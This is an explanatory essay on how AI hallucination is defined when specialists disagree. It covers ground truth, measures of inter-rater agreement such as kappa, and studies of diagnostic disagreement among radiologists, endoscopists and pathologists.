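# When experts disagree, what counts as a model hallucinating?

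## What do "hallucination" and "ground truth" mean?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a false or unsupported output that a model presents as fact. For example, a chatbot may recommend a drug that no manufacturer makes or cite a clinical trial that nobody ran. Anyone with a drug register or a trial database can find these errors. Errors in interpreting medical images are harder to identify because the people best qualified to check a model's output often disagree.

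Suppose a model receives an endoscopy image, a photograph from inside the bowel, of a patient with ulcerative colitis, a disease that inflames the lining of the colon. The model grades the inflammation as moderate. Five gastroenterologists then grade the same image, and three answer "moderate" while two answer "mild". The model is correct if the majority decides, but it would have been judged wrong if the hospital had asked only one of the two who answered "mild". Every definition of hallucination therefore has to specify, explicitly or implicitly, who or what determines the correct answer.

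### What evaluators compare the output with

The literature review in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces the term "hallucination" to psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus. AI researchers borrowed it loosely. A 2024 survey by Maleki and colleagues, which the review cites, found no consistent usage across fourteen bibliographic databases. That same year, Hicks and colleagues objected to the word itself, arguing that a language model is indifferent to truth and so cannot misperceive it.

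In AI, "hallucination" was first defined relative to a source text. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, find this sense in work on machine translation, where the word meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any passage that the input document does not support, even a true one, which is where the "unsupported" half of the usual definition comes from. Once models began answering questions without a source document, researchers compared the answers with facts about the world instead. The two senses can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that a fictional character has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who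 tests general knowledge might call it correct.

For models that describe pictures, the image replaces the document as the standard. Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*, count a description as hallucinated when it is inconsistent with what the image shows. They had ChatGPT-4 Omni write reports on 1,816 endoscopy images, using a prompt built around twelve diagnostic questions on matters such as polyp count, inflammation and bleeding. Four expert gastroenterologists then marked the reports sentence by sentence, and found only about 30% of them correct throughout. Because someone has to decide whether an image shows inflammation, the standard in practice was an expert's reading of the image. Khanal and colleagues give no figure for how often the four experts agreed, so it is hard to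 know how many "hallucinated" sentences a different expert would have accepted.

A firmer standard exists for models that produce images. When a hospital wants a shorter scan or a lower dose of radiation, the scanner's measurements may be noisy or incomplete, and the model fills in what is missing. *DREAM*, a position paper on nuclear medicine imaging by Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), defines hallucinations as abnormalities or artifacts that look realistic but are false when compared with a reference scan. In one of its examples, a model cleaned up a noisy PET scan and added lesions the patient did not have. The definition deliberately excludes removing a real lesion, which the paper treats as a general error, though other researchers count that as hallucination too. The paper's review of earlier work found other disagreements, including whether dream-like, implausible content qualifies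 and whether conventional reconstruction software can hallucinate.

In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose defining a hallucination, for any type of device, as a plausible error that may or may not affect the task at hand. In one example, a model sharpened a CT scan from a version with a quarter of the data and added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that were not in the patient. These could be recognised as errors only by comparison with a reference image, which a conventional algorithm had computed from the full measurements. Streaks from a badly angled scan don't count as hallucinations under this definition because a radiologist spots them at once. Plausibility depends on the observer, so an error that is obvious to a doctor may still be a hallucination for a patient who finds it convincing.

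The reference scan is about as good a standard as medicine offers, but it has two limits. A hospital that uses a model to avoid the full scan will have no full scan to compare the model's output with. The scan also shows only what the image should look like, so the five gastroenterologists can still split three to two over the grade even when the image is flawless. Granstedt and colleagues list disagreement among doctors, patients dropping out and missing follow-up data as reasons why the correct answer may be unknown.

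When the output is medical advice, evaluators check it against authoritative evidence. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. Most of their examples can be checked against a document. A model prescribes amoxicillin although the patient's notes record a severe penicillin allergy, or it describes a drug as approved when the regulator has not approved it. Their category of "diagnostic hallucination" is harder to check, since it covers wrong diagnoses and misread clinical signs, and a guideline rarely states what a particular patient has. To test models on real case reports, Kim and colleagues had physicians mark the hallucinations and rate the risk of each, so the standard was again a doctor's judgement.

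*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the most abstract definition. It assumes a ground-truth function f that assigns exactly one correct output, f(s), to every possible input s. A model h hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, h(s) differs from f(s) for at least one input s. The paper proves that every computable model hallucinates with respect to some f. The proof lists all the states the model passes through in training and all the inputs, then constructs f to differ from the first state's output on the first input, from the second state's output on the second input, and so on, so that no state matches f on every input.

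The theorem is sound, but it doesn't help with the colitis image because Xu and colleagues assume a single correct output. They say they want to avoid the difficult problem of formalizing correctness in the real world. Somebody still has to choose whether the one grade the function returns for the image should be "moderate" or "mild".

Liu and colleagues try to bring all these definitions under one scheme, which is useful mainly because it makes that choice visible. An evaluator must specify a reference world (a document, a database, a set of facts), a rule for which part of it bears on the input, and a conflict policy for choosing between sources that disagree. Together these determine whether each claim in the output is true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For the colitis image, the reference world could be the five readings. "Moderate"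 is then true under majority rule, unknown if the policy requires unanimity, and false if the policy is to follow the most senior reader and that reader said "mild". Liu and colleagues add that evaluators should mark a claim they cannot evaluate as unknown or ambiguous rather than automatically treating it as a hallucination. This seems right, though whoever writes the conflict policy must still decide how much disagreement makes a claim impossible to evaluate.

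### Wrong answers that come with a hedge

Definitions also differ on whether the model's confidence matters. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for software that detects hallucinations in Arabic answers. Under its rule for annotators, a fabricated or unsupported claim is a hallucination if the model presents it as fact. A wrong answer given with hesitation, or with an admission that the model does not know, is an error instead.

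The rule differed even between this competition's two datasets. Under the guidelines for the second, HalluTruthQA, a single incorrect, unsupported or misleading claim makes the whole response a hallucination, with no exception for hedging. Teams in the detection task trained their systems on the combined labels from both datasets but were tested only on examples from the first.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), a different group from the medical one, argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that researchers should adopt the stricter usage everywhere. They argue that a confident wrong answer is more dangerous than a doubtful one because it gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought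 researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported having done so.

Under the rule, a model that answers "mild to moderate, and readers may differ" in a disputed case cannot hallucinate about the grade, whichever grade the evaluators adopt. If a model answers "moderate" without a hedge, whether it has hallucinated depends entirely on the grade they adopt. Evaluators can usually tell from the text whether an answer is hedged, but they still need a standard to judge whether it is wrong.

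The finer categories that this audit proposes depend on the official answer in the same way. When a model gives a confident wrong answer, the evaluator rephrases the question about ten times. If any phrasing produces the correct answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model had access to the knowledge and misapplied it. If none does and the model never voices doubt, the error is a "confabulation". If the official grade is "mild", and the model answers "moderate" to nine phrasings and "mild" to one, its usual answer is classified as a semantic illusion. If the official grade were "moderate", the same model would be right on nine of the ten phrasings.

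### Ground truth and reference standard

Ground truth is the answer that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model, whether or not it is true. The reference standard is the procedure that produces this answer, such as a biopsy, one expert's reading or a panel vote.

Many authors use "ground truth" and "reference standard" interchangeably. *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, a primer for radiologists, gives "ground truth" as another name for the reference standard. The options it lists are examination of tissue under a microscope, follow-up examinations, a different kind of scan and clinical outcomes such as survival. If none of these is suitable, people have to label the images, and the developer must decide how many readers to use, how expert they should be and how to resolve their disagreements. Some of these options provide much stronger evidence than others, but a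 tumour that a pathologist finds in the tissue gets the same label in the dataset as one that a single radiologist thinks he sees on a scan.

The phrase "ground truth" hides the difference between what is true and what experts believe. A legal analysis of European device rules, *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, defines it as information "known to be true" and notes that experts such as radiologists often establish it. But the radiologists are establishing what they believe, and calling that known truth adds nothing to their evidence. The analysis also points out that the EU's Medical Device Regulation does not require manufacturers to disclose which ground truth they used.

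Ground truth can be hard to choose, as it is for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Doctors have traditionally confirmed it by surgery, with or without a tissue sample. But both methods have known limitations, and as *The problem with the 'truth'* explains, clinicians no longer have a clear gold standard for the disease. A developer could instead ask an expert radiologist to label MRI scans, but the model would then learn to reproduce that radiologist's opinion, including any mistakes.

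The 2024 update of CLAIM, a checklist for papers on AI in medical imaging, replaced "ground truth" with "reference standard", according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*. The update also asks researchers to report the annotators' qualifications and how much their readings varied, both between annotators and when the same annotator read a case twice. If the reference standard is wrong on 10 of 100 cases, a model that gets every case right will score 90%. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, warns about this kind of inflated error rate and about the reverse problem, in which a model looks accurate because it repeats the biases of the doctors who wrote the labels.

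### How to measure agreement

When experts supply the reference standard, it is natural to check how much they agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two readers give the same answer. With more than two readers, one can count the pairs that agree. The five gastroenterologists form ten pairs, of which three agree on "moderate" and one agrees on "mild", so pairwise agreement on that image is 40%, even though three of the five (60%) chose "moderate".

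Percentage agreement flatters readers when one answer is very common. Two radiologists who call nearly every scan normal will agree on nearly every scan, even if neither of them looks at the pictures. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each reader gave positive answers at their own overall rate but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when readers agree less often than expected by chance.

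For example, two readers review the same 100 images. Both see a lesion in 10 images, neither sees one in 80, only the first reader sees one in five, and only the second sees one in the other five. They agree on 90 images, so Po is 0.90. Each reader reports a lesion in 15 images, so by chance both would report one in 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the images, and neither would in 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Pe is the sum, 0.745, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61.

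Suppose lesions are rarer, so that both readers see one in only 1 image and neither sees one in 89. As before, each reader alone sees a lesion in 5 of the remaining 10 images. Agreement is still 90%, but each reader now reports lesions in only 6 images, so Pe rises to 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887 and kappa falls to 0.11.

| | Both see a lesion | Only one reader does | Neither does | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
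|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions fairly common | 10 | 5 + 5 | 80 | 90% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| Lesions rare | 1 | 5 + 5 | 89 | 90% | 88.7% | 0.11 |

The drop in kappa may reflect a sample with few lesions rather than worse readers. In the first set, at least one reader saw a lesion in 20 images, and the other reader confirmed it in 10 of them. In the second set, at least one reader saw a lesion in 11 images, and the other confirmed it in only one. Almost all of the second pair's agreement was therefore on images where neither reader saw a lesion. This makes it hard to compare a kappa from a screening programme with one from a specialist clinic unless the counts are also published.

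Plain kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so "mild" against "moderate" counts as much as "mild" against "severe". For ordered grades, researchers often use a weighted version, which penalizes large gaps more than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is more flexible. It works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can be used for categories, ordered grades and measurements. It equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

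For measurements, such as the diameter of a polyp in millimetres, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation coefficient. It estimates the share of variation in the readings that comes from differences between cases rather than from differences between readers or random error. If the polyps range from 2 to 30 millimetres and readers differ by about one, the coefficient will be close to 1. If all the polyps measure between 4 and 6 millimetres, the same one-millimetre differences will lower it. The coefficient has several versions, which can give different results. When one reader always measures two millimetres more than the other, a version that measures consistency ignores the offset, while one that measures absolute agreement counts it as disagreement.

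None of these measures shows whether the readers are right, since two readers who overlook the same lesion agree perfectly about it. Agreement also depends heavily on what information the readers have. In HalluScoring, two annotators judged the answers of 17 language models to 827 questions, and their kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 depending on the model, which Alansari and colleagues call almost perfect. But these annotators had verified answers and supporting evidence, while the gastroenterologists had only the image, and the dataset's makers had already filtered the questions for clarity and factual validity. One sample question asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. The verified answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945, so the label for a model that answered "in 1945" is "hallucinated", because it accepted a false premise.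 With the verified answer in front of them, two careful people will nearly always choose the same label. The high kappa shows that the annotators reliably compared answers with a key, but not how often experts would have agreed on the key.

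## How often do specialists disagree about the same case?

Specialists reading the same image agree almost completely on some questions and little better than chance on others. They can differ over whether a finding is there, which category it belongs to, or how severe it is. One radiologist may see a nodule (a small rounded spot) on a lung scan where another sees only a blood vessel. One endoscopist may call a polyp flat while another calls it dome-shaped. The gastroenterologists who split three to two between "moderate" and "mild" all saw inflammation but disagreed about its severity. If a model reports a nodule that no reference reader marked, an evaluator will probably say the model invented it, but may treat a severity grade one step from the reference grade as a difference of opinion.

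### Whether a finding is there

The Lung Image Database Consortium, a group of academic centres and imaging companies, collected chest CT scans for developing and testing software. It wanted to record every nodule in each scan without forcing its radiologists to agree. Four radiologists first marked each scan on their own. Each then reviewed the scan again while looking at their own marks and the other three's, which were anonymous.

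In the first round of one of the consortium's earlier studies, reported by Samuel Armato and colleagues, at least one radiologist marked a nodule of 3 millimetres or more in 71 places, but all four did so in only 24 (34%). In the second round the total fell to 59. All four radiologists marked 27 of these (46%), three marked another 3, two marked 12, and only one radiologist marked each of the other 17. The number of unanimous nodules rose by just three, so most of the rise from 34% to 46% comes from the smaller total, and the percentages make the radiologists look more persuadable than they were.

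The 17 lone marks are harder to attribute to oversight. In the first round, a lone mark could mean that the other three radiologists had overlooked something. By the end of the second, they had presumably seen where the mark was and still declined to add their own. Some of them may have judged the spot smaller than 3 millimetres or taken it for a scar. An apparent disagreement about whether something is there can therefore be a disagreement about its size or category.

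Anyone who tests nodule-finding software on these scans has to decide how many radiologists must mark a nodule for it to count. There are 59 nodules if one radiologist's mark is enough, 42 if it takes two, 30 if it takes three and 27 if it takes all four. Software that found exactly the 27 unanimous nodules would score perfectly if all four marks were required, but would miss more than half the nodules if one mark were enough.

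The consortium's public collection, LIDC-IDRI, now holds 1,018 scans, and researchers still rely on it, as in *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules* (September 2026). Some researchers remove the difficult cases first. *Efficient pulmonary nodules classification using radiomics and different artificial intelligence strategies* kept only 551 of the scans. Of the excluded scans, some lacked nodule coordinates, many contained nodules that radiologists had rated in the middle of a five-point scale from benign to malignant, and some came from patients on whom the radiologists had not reached a consensus. The radiologists' ratings divided the remaining nodules into 506 benign and 501 malignant. A model tested on this set is tested on few of the nodules that the radiologists found difficult.

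Endoscopists have similar trouble with capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a pill-sized camera and a specialist reviews the video. Cortegoso Valdivia, Deding and colleagues (2022), in *Inter/Intra-Observer Agreement in Video-Capsule Endoscopy*, reviewed 60 studies in which readers looked for bleeding, ulcers, polyps and other findings, or rated how clean the bowel was. The team rated agreement as good or perfect in only 23% of 479 comparisons between different readers, and in 36% of 75 comparisons between one reader's two readings of the same material.

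These percentages depend on a demanding scale, which calls a kappa "good" only from 0.80 and "weak" from 0.40 to 0.59. The widely used Landis and Koch scale calls almost the same range "moderate". The pooled kappas don't depend on these labels. They were 0.46 between readers and 0.54 for readers compared with themselves. If those averages are right, a reader who watches the same video twice is only slightly more consistent than two colleagues who each watch it once. But the two averages come from partly different studies, and results varied so much across studies that neither average is a good guide to any particular clinic.

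Readers agreed much more when they measured something. The pooled intraclass correlation was 0.83 between readers and 0.84 between repeat readings by the same reader, though these figures aren't directly comparable with a kappa of 0.46. Cortegoso Valdivia and colleagues suggest that quantities leave less room for different definitions than categories do. They also found signs of publication bias in the studies using this coefficient, so the true figures may be lower.

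### Which category it belongs to

Endoscopists describe the shape of polyps and early tumours with the Paris classification, which Western and Japanese physicians drew up in 2002. Type Ip growths hang from a stalk, and type Is growths sit on the bowel wall without one. Types IIa and IIb are flat or nearly flat, and types IIc and III are sunken. The shape helps doctors estimate whether a growth has invaded deeper tissue, which affects how they remove it.

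Gupta, Seleq and colleagues (2023), in *Interobserver Reliability of the Paris Classification for Superficial Gastrointestinal Tract Neoplasms*, found five studies in which at least five endoscopists had classified the same growths. Four studies covered the colon, with 204 endoscopists and 211 growths in total, and their kappa values ranged from 0.42 to 0.54. The lowest came from seven international experts who watched 85 short video clips and had a pairwise agreement of 67%. The fifth study, of growths in the stomach, reported a weighted kappa of 0.65, which is only loosely comparable with the other four.

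Experience did not reliably improve agreement. In an Italian study, experts had a lower kappa than trainees (0.47 against 0.63), though with only 13 endoscopists the difference could be due to chance. A South Korean study found almost no difference.

There is also no good evidence that teaching improves agreement. Three of the studies gave endoscopists a lesson on the classification and tested them again. Kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.61 in the Italian study. In the South Korean one it rose from 0.51 to 0.62 but had fallen to 0.58 four months later. Among the international experts it fell from 0.42 to 0.38. Gupta and colleagues found no significant change overall. Even the two increases are hard to interpret, because the South Korean researchers gave no confidence intervals and the Italian researchers used still images before the lesson and videos after it.

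Merging categories worked better, but the result depended on which categories were merged. When the researchers who had tested the seven experts reduced the scheme to two groups, polypoid and non-polypoid, kappa hardly changed (0.43). It rose to 0.55 when they used three groups, one of which combined type Is growths with flat ones. Endoscopists using the three-group scheme no longer have to decide whether a low dome counts as flat, as they still do with two groups. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about low domes. The three-group scheme does lose some useful detail, because it cannot describe broad, spreading growths that are partly raised and partly sunken.

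Some disagreements about category are only differences in vocabulary. Song, Samnani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Inter-Observer Agreement in Endoscopic Findings with Standardized Terminology*, had three trainees and an expert label 150 endoscopy images. The four then settled on a common set of terms and relabelled the same images. Agreement improved, most of all on anatomical landmarks in the upper digestive tract. But the trainees had worked out the terms with the expert whose answers served as the reference, so they may have picked up the expert's opinions too.

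The most detailed evidence on disagreement over diagnostic categories comes from pathology. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 practising pathologists in eight US states to diagnose breast biopsies, using one glass slide per biopsy. They divided 240 biopsies into four sets of 60 and gave each pathologist one set. This produced 6,900 readings, or 27 to 30 per slide.

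The pathologists' answers fell into four categories. The mildest was benign tissue. The next was atypia, in which the cells look abnormal and the woman has a higher risk of cancer later. The third was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cells that look cancerous fill the milk ducts but have not broken out of them. The most severe was invasive cancer, in which cancer cells have spread beyond the ducts into the surrounding tissue.

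The reference standard was a panel of three internationally recognized breast pathologists. They diagnosed all 240 slides independently, then settled their disagreements in four full-day meetings. Before any discussion, all three agreed on 180 slides (75%).

The participants gave the same diagnosis as the panel in 75.3% of their readings. Each row of the table shows how they read the slides that the panel placed in one category.

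| Panel's diagnosis | Read as benign | Read as atypia | Read as DCIS | Read as invasive | Same as panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,803 | 200 | 46 | 21 | 87% |
| Atypia | 719 | 990 | 353 | 8 | 48% |
| DCIS | 133 | 146 | 1,764 | 54 | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 3 | 0 | 23 | 637 | 96% |

On the atypia slides, participants chose a milder diagnosis than the panel in 35% of readings and a more serious one in 17%. Of the 27 pathologists who read one of these slides, 13 answered atypia, nine benign and five DCIS. Two of these pathologists picked at random would agree only about 35% of the time. The choice matters to the patient because a diagnosis of DCIS can lead to surgery, radiation or hormone treatment.

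The panel's verdicts were opinions too, so it is hard to say how many of the mismatches were mistakes. Its members' first readings matched the final verdict 90% of the time overall and 80% of the time for atypia, and even these figures are inflated because the members helped to decide the verdict. In 17 cases, the panel was split at first and then settled on a diagnosis that differed from the participants' most frequent one. The results changed little when Elmore and colleagues used the participants' most frequent diagnosis as the reference in those cases, or when they left the cases out. They also acknowledge having no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do.

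Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel in 80% of readings, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. Participants also had some sense of which cases were difficult. They matched the panel in 79% of the readings in which they felt fairly confident and in 60% of the rest.

Specialists may disagree about a woman's diagnosis before she has a biopsy. Elmore and colleagues cite earlier research that found extensive variability in how radiologists read mammograms. In their own study, participants agreed with the panel in 81% of readings when the woman's mammogram had shown almost entirely fatty tissue, compared with 70% when it had shown extremely dense tissue.

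The overall figure of 75% reflects the choice of cases, because the researchers included many difficult slides to measure agreement on them precisely. Atypia made up 30% of the test set but accounts for only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports a later analysis in which Elmore and colleagues adjusted the results to the mix of diagnoses among US women in their fifties and estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses.

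The same adjustment makes a diagnosis of atypia look less reliable. In the test set, the panel agreed with 990 of the participants' 1,336 atypia readings, or 74%. In the realistic mix, it would agree with about 38% and reclassify 54% as benign. Benign biopsies are so common in practice that even a small tendency to over-read them produces more false diagnoses of atypia than confirmed ones. Over-representing difficult cases in the test set therefore made pathologists look worse overall but better at diagnosing atypia, which gave them the most trouble. Neither set of figures accounts for the extra slides, special stains and second opinions that pathologists can use at work.

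Results in other studies of breast biopsies also vary with how the cases were chosen. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, an evidence review, reports how often pathologists misread benign tissue as DCIS. The highest rate was 3.2% among studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples, 9.6% among studies with enriched samples, and 34.5% among studies made up entirely of cases selected for a second opinion.

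Pathologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings. In a second phase of the breast biopsy research, 49 pathologists read their 60 slides again at least nine months after the first reading. The table compares their consistency with the agreement between different pathologists in the first phase.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
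| Benign | 84% | 77% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |

The same pathologist reached the same answer only about half the time. If each pathologist had applied their own threshold for atypia consistently, the first column would be close to 100% and only the second would be low. A developer who asks one expert to label each slide once will therefore record some answers that the expert would not give again.

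Pathologists have known for decades that they disagree about borderline breast lesions. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* cites an early study in which there was no case on which all five pathologists agreed. In another, six pathologists who had first learned standardized criteria all agreed on 58% of cases. The two studies used different slides, so the criteria may not account for the whole difference.

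### How severe it is

Once pathologists agree that a woman has DCIS, they still have to grade it as low, intermediate or high. The grade matters more now that doctors are considering whether some women could go without surgery. In *Reliability of preoperative breast biopsies showing ductal carcinoma in situ*, an experienced pathologist regraded biopsies without knowing the original grade. Of the 158 biopsies with an original grade, 109 (69%) received the same grade again, which gives a kappa of about 0.51. All but one of the 49 changes were by a single step. Nine of the 36 low-grade biopsies moved up to intermediate, and none moved to high.

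Some of the variation comes from specialists' individual habits. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine breast pathologists from several countries graded more than 400 slides. Some tended to give lower grades and others higher ones. Combining the low and intermediate grades reduced the variation only slightly.

Differences of this kind also appear in routine work. *Significant inter- and intra-laboratory variation in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* covers 4,901 patients in the Netherlands. In one laboratory, one pathologist graded 15% of cases as intermediate and another graded 77% as intermediate. The two graded different patients, and some pathologists in the study graded as few as ten, so part of the gap may be chance. This was one of only two laboratories, out of eight examined, where the differences between colleagues were statistically significant.

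Grading is harder still in Barrett's oesophagus, in which tissue like that of the intestine replaces the lining of the lower gullet. The condition occasionally leads to cancer, so doctors take biopsies and pathologists check them for dysplasia, the abnormal growth that can precede cancer. They report no dysplasia, low-grade dysplasia or high-grade dysplasia, or "indefinite" when they cannot tell.

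van der Wel, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Histopathologist Features Predictive of Diagnostic Concordance at Expert Level*, sent digital slides of 55 biopsies to 51 pathologists in more than 20 countries. The reference was a panel of four pathologists with long experience of the disease. The participants matched its diagnosis in 79% of readings when there was no dysplasia and in 71% when the dysplasia was high-grade. For low-grade dysplasia the figure was 42%, and for "indefinite" it was 23%. Even the four panel members had no majority diagnosis on 21 of the 55 biopsies until they discussed them.

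In 8.8% of readings, the panel saw definite dysplasia and the participant saw none, or the reverse, a difference that could change the patient's treatment. Van der Wel and colleagues then showed the participants a second slide of each biopsy, stained for the protein p53, which can help reveal dysplasia. The rate fell only to 8.3%.

This test set also contained a much higher share of difficult cases than a pathologist normally sees. Participants matched the panel in 58% of readings of the ordinary slides. In a Northern Irish register, about 92% of Barrett's patients had no dysplasia. Van der Wel and colleagues estimate that with that mix of cases, and with the p53 stain available, the panel would confirm 81% of diagnoses.

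Specialists find it hard to agree on low-grade dysplasia, even after trying to settle the criteria. In *Discordance Among Pathologists in the United States and Europe* (Vennalaganti, Kanakadandi and colleagues, 2017), three pathologists met to refine the definition, and seven experienced pathologists then read 79 slides. Kappa was 0.43 for high-grade dysplasia but only 0.11 for low-grade. The researchers had hoped the refined criteria would improve agreement on low-grade dysplasia, but concluded that the criteria had not. The three Europeans agreed with one another more than the four Americans did (overall kappa 0.65 against 0.44), and the researchers could not explain why.

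A similar attempt failed for squamous dysplasia, which affects the ordinary lining of the gullet. In *An international inter-rater agreement study in the challenging diagnosis of squamous dysplasia* (2025), ten pathologists read 75 biopsies, met to refine the criteria, compiled an illustrated atlas and read the biopsies again. Overall kappa was 0.35 before the meeting and 0.32 after it. Agreement on high-grade dysplasia was good both times, but kappa for low-grade and indefinite cases stayed below 0.2.

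### Clear cases and borderline cases

Across endoscopy, pathology and radiology, specialists tend to agree about clear examples and disagree near the boundaries between categories. The most direct evidence comes from the Barrett's biopsies, which van der Wel and colleagues ranked by the diagnoses they had received. Participants largely agreed at both ends of the range, and opinions shifted gradually in between. Much of the disagreement about dysplasia was over its grade. If low-grade and high-grade count as one answer, participants matched the panel in 78% of readings of the dysplastic biopsies.

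Endoscopists also agree more when they don't have to distinguish low domes from flat polyps. The lung scans fit this pattern less well because the counts of marks don't show how large or obvious each nodule was. Still, all four radiologists recognised the same 27 nodules, and the remaining 32 included many that only one radiologist called a nodule of at least 3 millimetres.

In the study by Vennalaganti and colleagues, kappa was only 0.22 for biopsies without dysplasia, which seems to contradict the pattern because these ought to be clear cases. The researchers suspect that their seven pathologists expected to find dysplasia, since they knew what the study was about and most of the slides contained it. The pathologists would probably agree more often in ordinary practice, where most Barrett's patients have no dysplasia.

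Serious diagnoses can also be hard to spot. One slide in the breast study showed mostly DCIS, with a tiny area of invasive cancer. Two of the three panel members missed that area when they read the slide alone, and the panel confirmed the invasion only when it met.

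## Why do experts disagree, and is there always a right answer?

The two panel members who missed the tiny area of invasive cancer had overlooked something that was on the slide. Many disagreements are not oversights. Suppose that one gastroenterologist grades a colitis image as "mild" and a colleague grades it as "moderate". There are at least five possible reasons:

- She clicked the wrong box (a slip).
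- She doesn't know that the patient has just started taking steroids, which reduce inflammation (missing information).
- She wants stronger evidence than her colleague does before choosing a grade that leads to a stronger drug (a different threshold for acting).
- The photograph is too blurred to show whether the lining is ulcerated (an ambiguous image).
- Both doctors see exactly the same inflammation, and it lies about where "mild" shades into "moderate" (a category boundary drawn across a continuum).

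The two answers look the same whatever the reason, so it takes further evidence to tell the causes apart.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Slip | On a second look, the reader changes the answer and calls the first one a mistake |
| Missing information | Readers converge once they all have the history or a further test |
| Different thresholds | Readers give similar probabilities but different verdicts, and the verdicts shift when the costs of a mistake change |
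| Ambiguous image | Readers disagree even about what they see, and a sharper image or a biopsy settles it |
| Boundary on a continuum | Readers put the cases in the same order of severity but divide the order at different points |

### Testing for the causes

In *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology*, Allison, Reisch and colleagues (2014) looked for the causes of disagreement in transcripts of 16 hours of meetings, at which three experienced breast pathologists discussed 201 cases. Some disagreements were clerical errors that put a written diagnosis in the wrong category. Others came from poor slides or too little tissue. When the cause lay with the pathologists themselves, they usually differed over whether a slide met the criteria for a diagnosis, most often atypia. This is useful evidence, but people explaining their answers in front of colleagues may defend an oversight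 as if it had been an opinion.

Slips probably account for only a small part of the disagreement over breast biopsies. They should affect easy and hard slides about equally, but pathologists who reread the same slides were far less consistent about atypia than about invasive cancer.

Missing information is easier to test because researchers can supply it. In *Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation*, Matthew Test reports an experiment in which six radiologists at two children's hospitals read chest X-rays of 100 children with suspected pneumonia. They read the X-rays first without any history and then, six months later, with the child's age, symptoms and examination findings. Agreement clearly improved on only one sign, air bronchograms (airways that stand out against clogged lung), where kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.53. Agreement on whether there was an infiltrate, the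 shadow that suggests pneumonia, didn't change significantly.

After reading the patients' histories, each radiologist reversed an average of 10 of their 100 verdicts on alveolar infiltrate, the type most suggestive of bacterial pneumonia. But three became more likely to report it and two became less likely. On one three-year-old's X-ray, four radiologists switched to reporting an infiltrate and one switched to not reporting it, after all had read the same note about a cough and crackling sounds in the left lung. The history may matter more in ordinary practice, because the questionnaire in this study had already directed the radiologists to signs of pneumonia.

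A radiologist who worries most about missing pneumonia will diagnose it on weaker signs than one who worries most about prescribing needless antibiotics. If radiologists differed only in this threshold, those who diagnosed more pneumonia would miss fewer cases. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, tested this with 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, where X-rays are assigned to radiologists largely by chance. They counted a miss when a patient went home undiagnosed and returned with pneumonia within ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more, so some must have been worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

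Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in decisions. That figure depends on their model, in which radiologists treat a missed pneumonia as about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. A less skilled radiologist with these priorities should diagnose pneumonia more readily to avoid missing cases, so making everyone diagnose at the same rate could harm patients. Skill doesn't fit neatly into the list of five causes, because a less skilled radiologist may overlook a sign or may find an X-ray ambiguous that a colleague finds clear.

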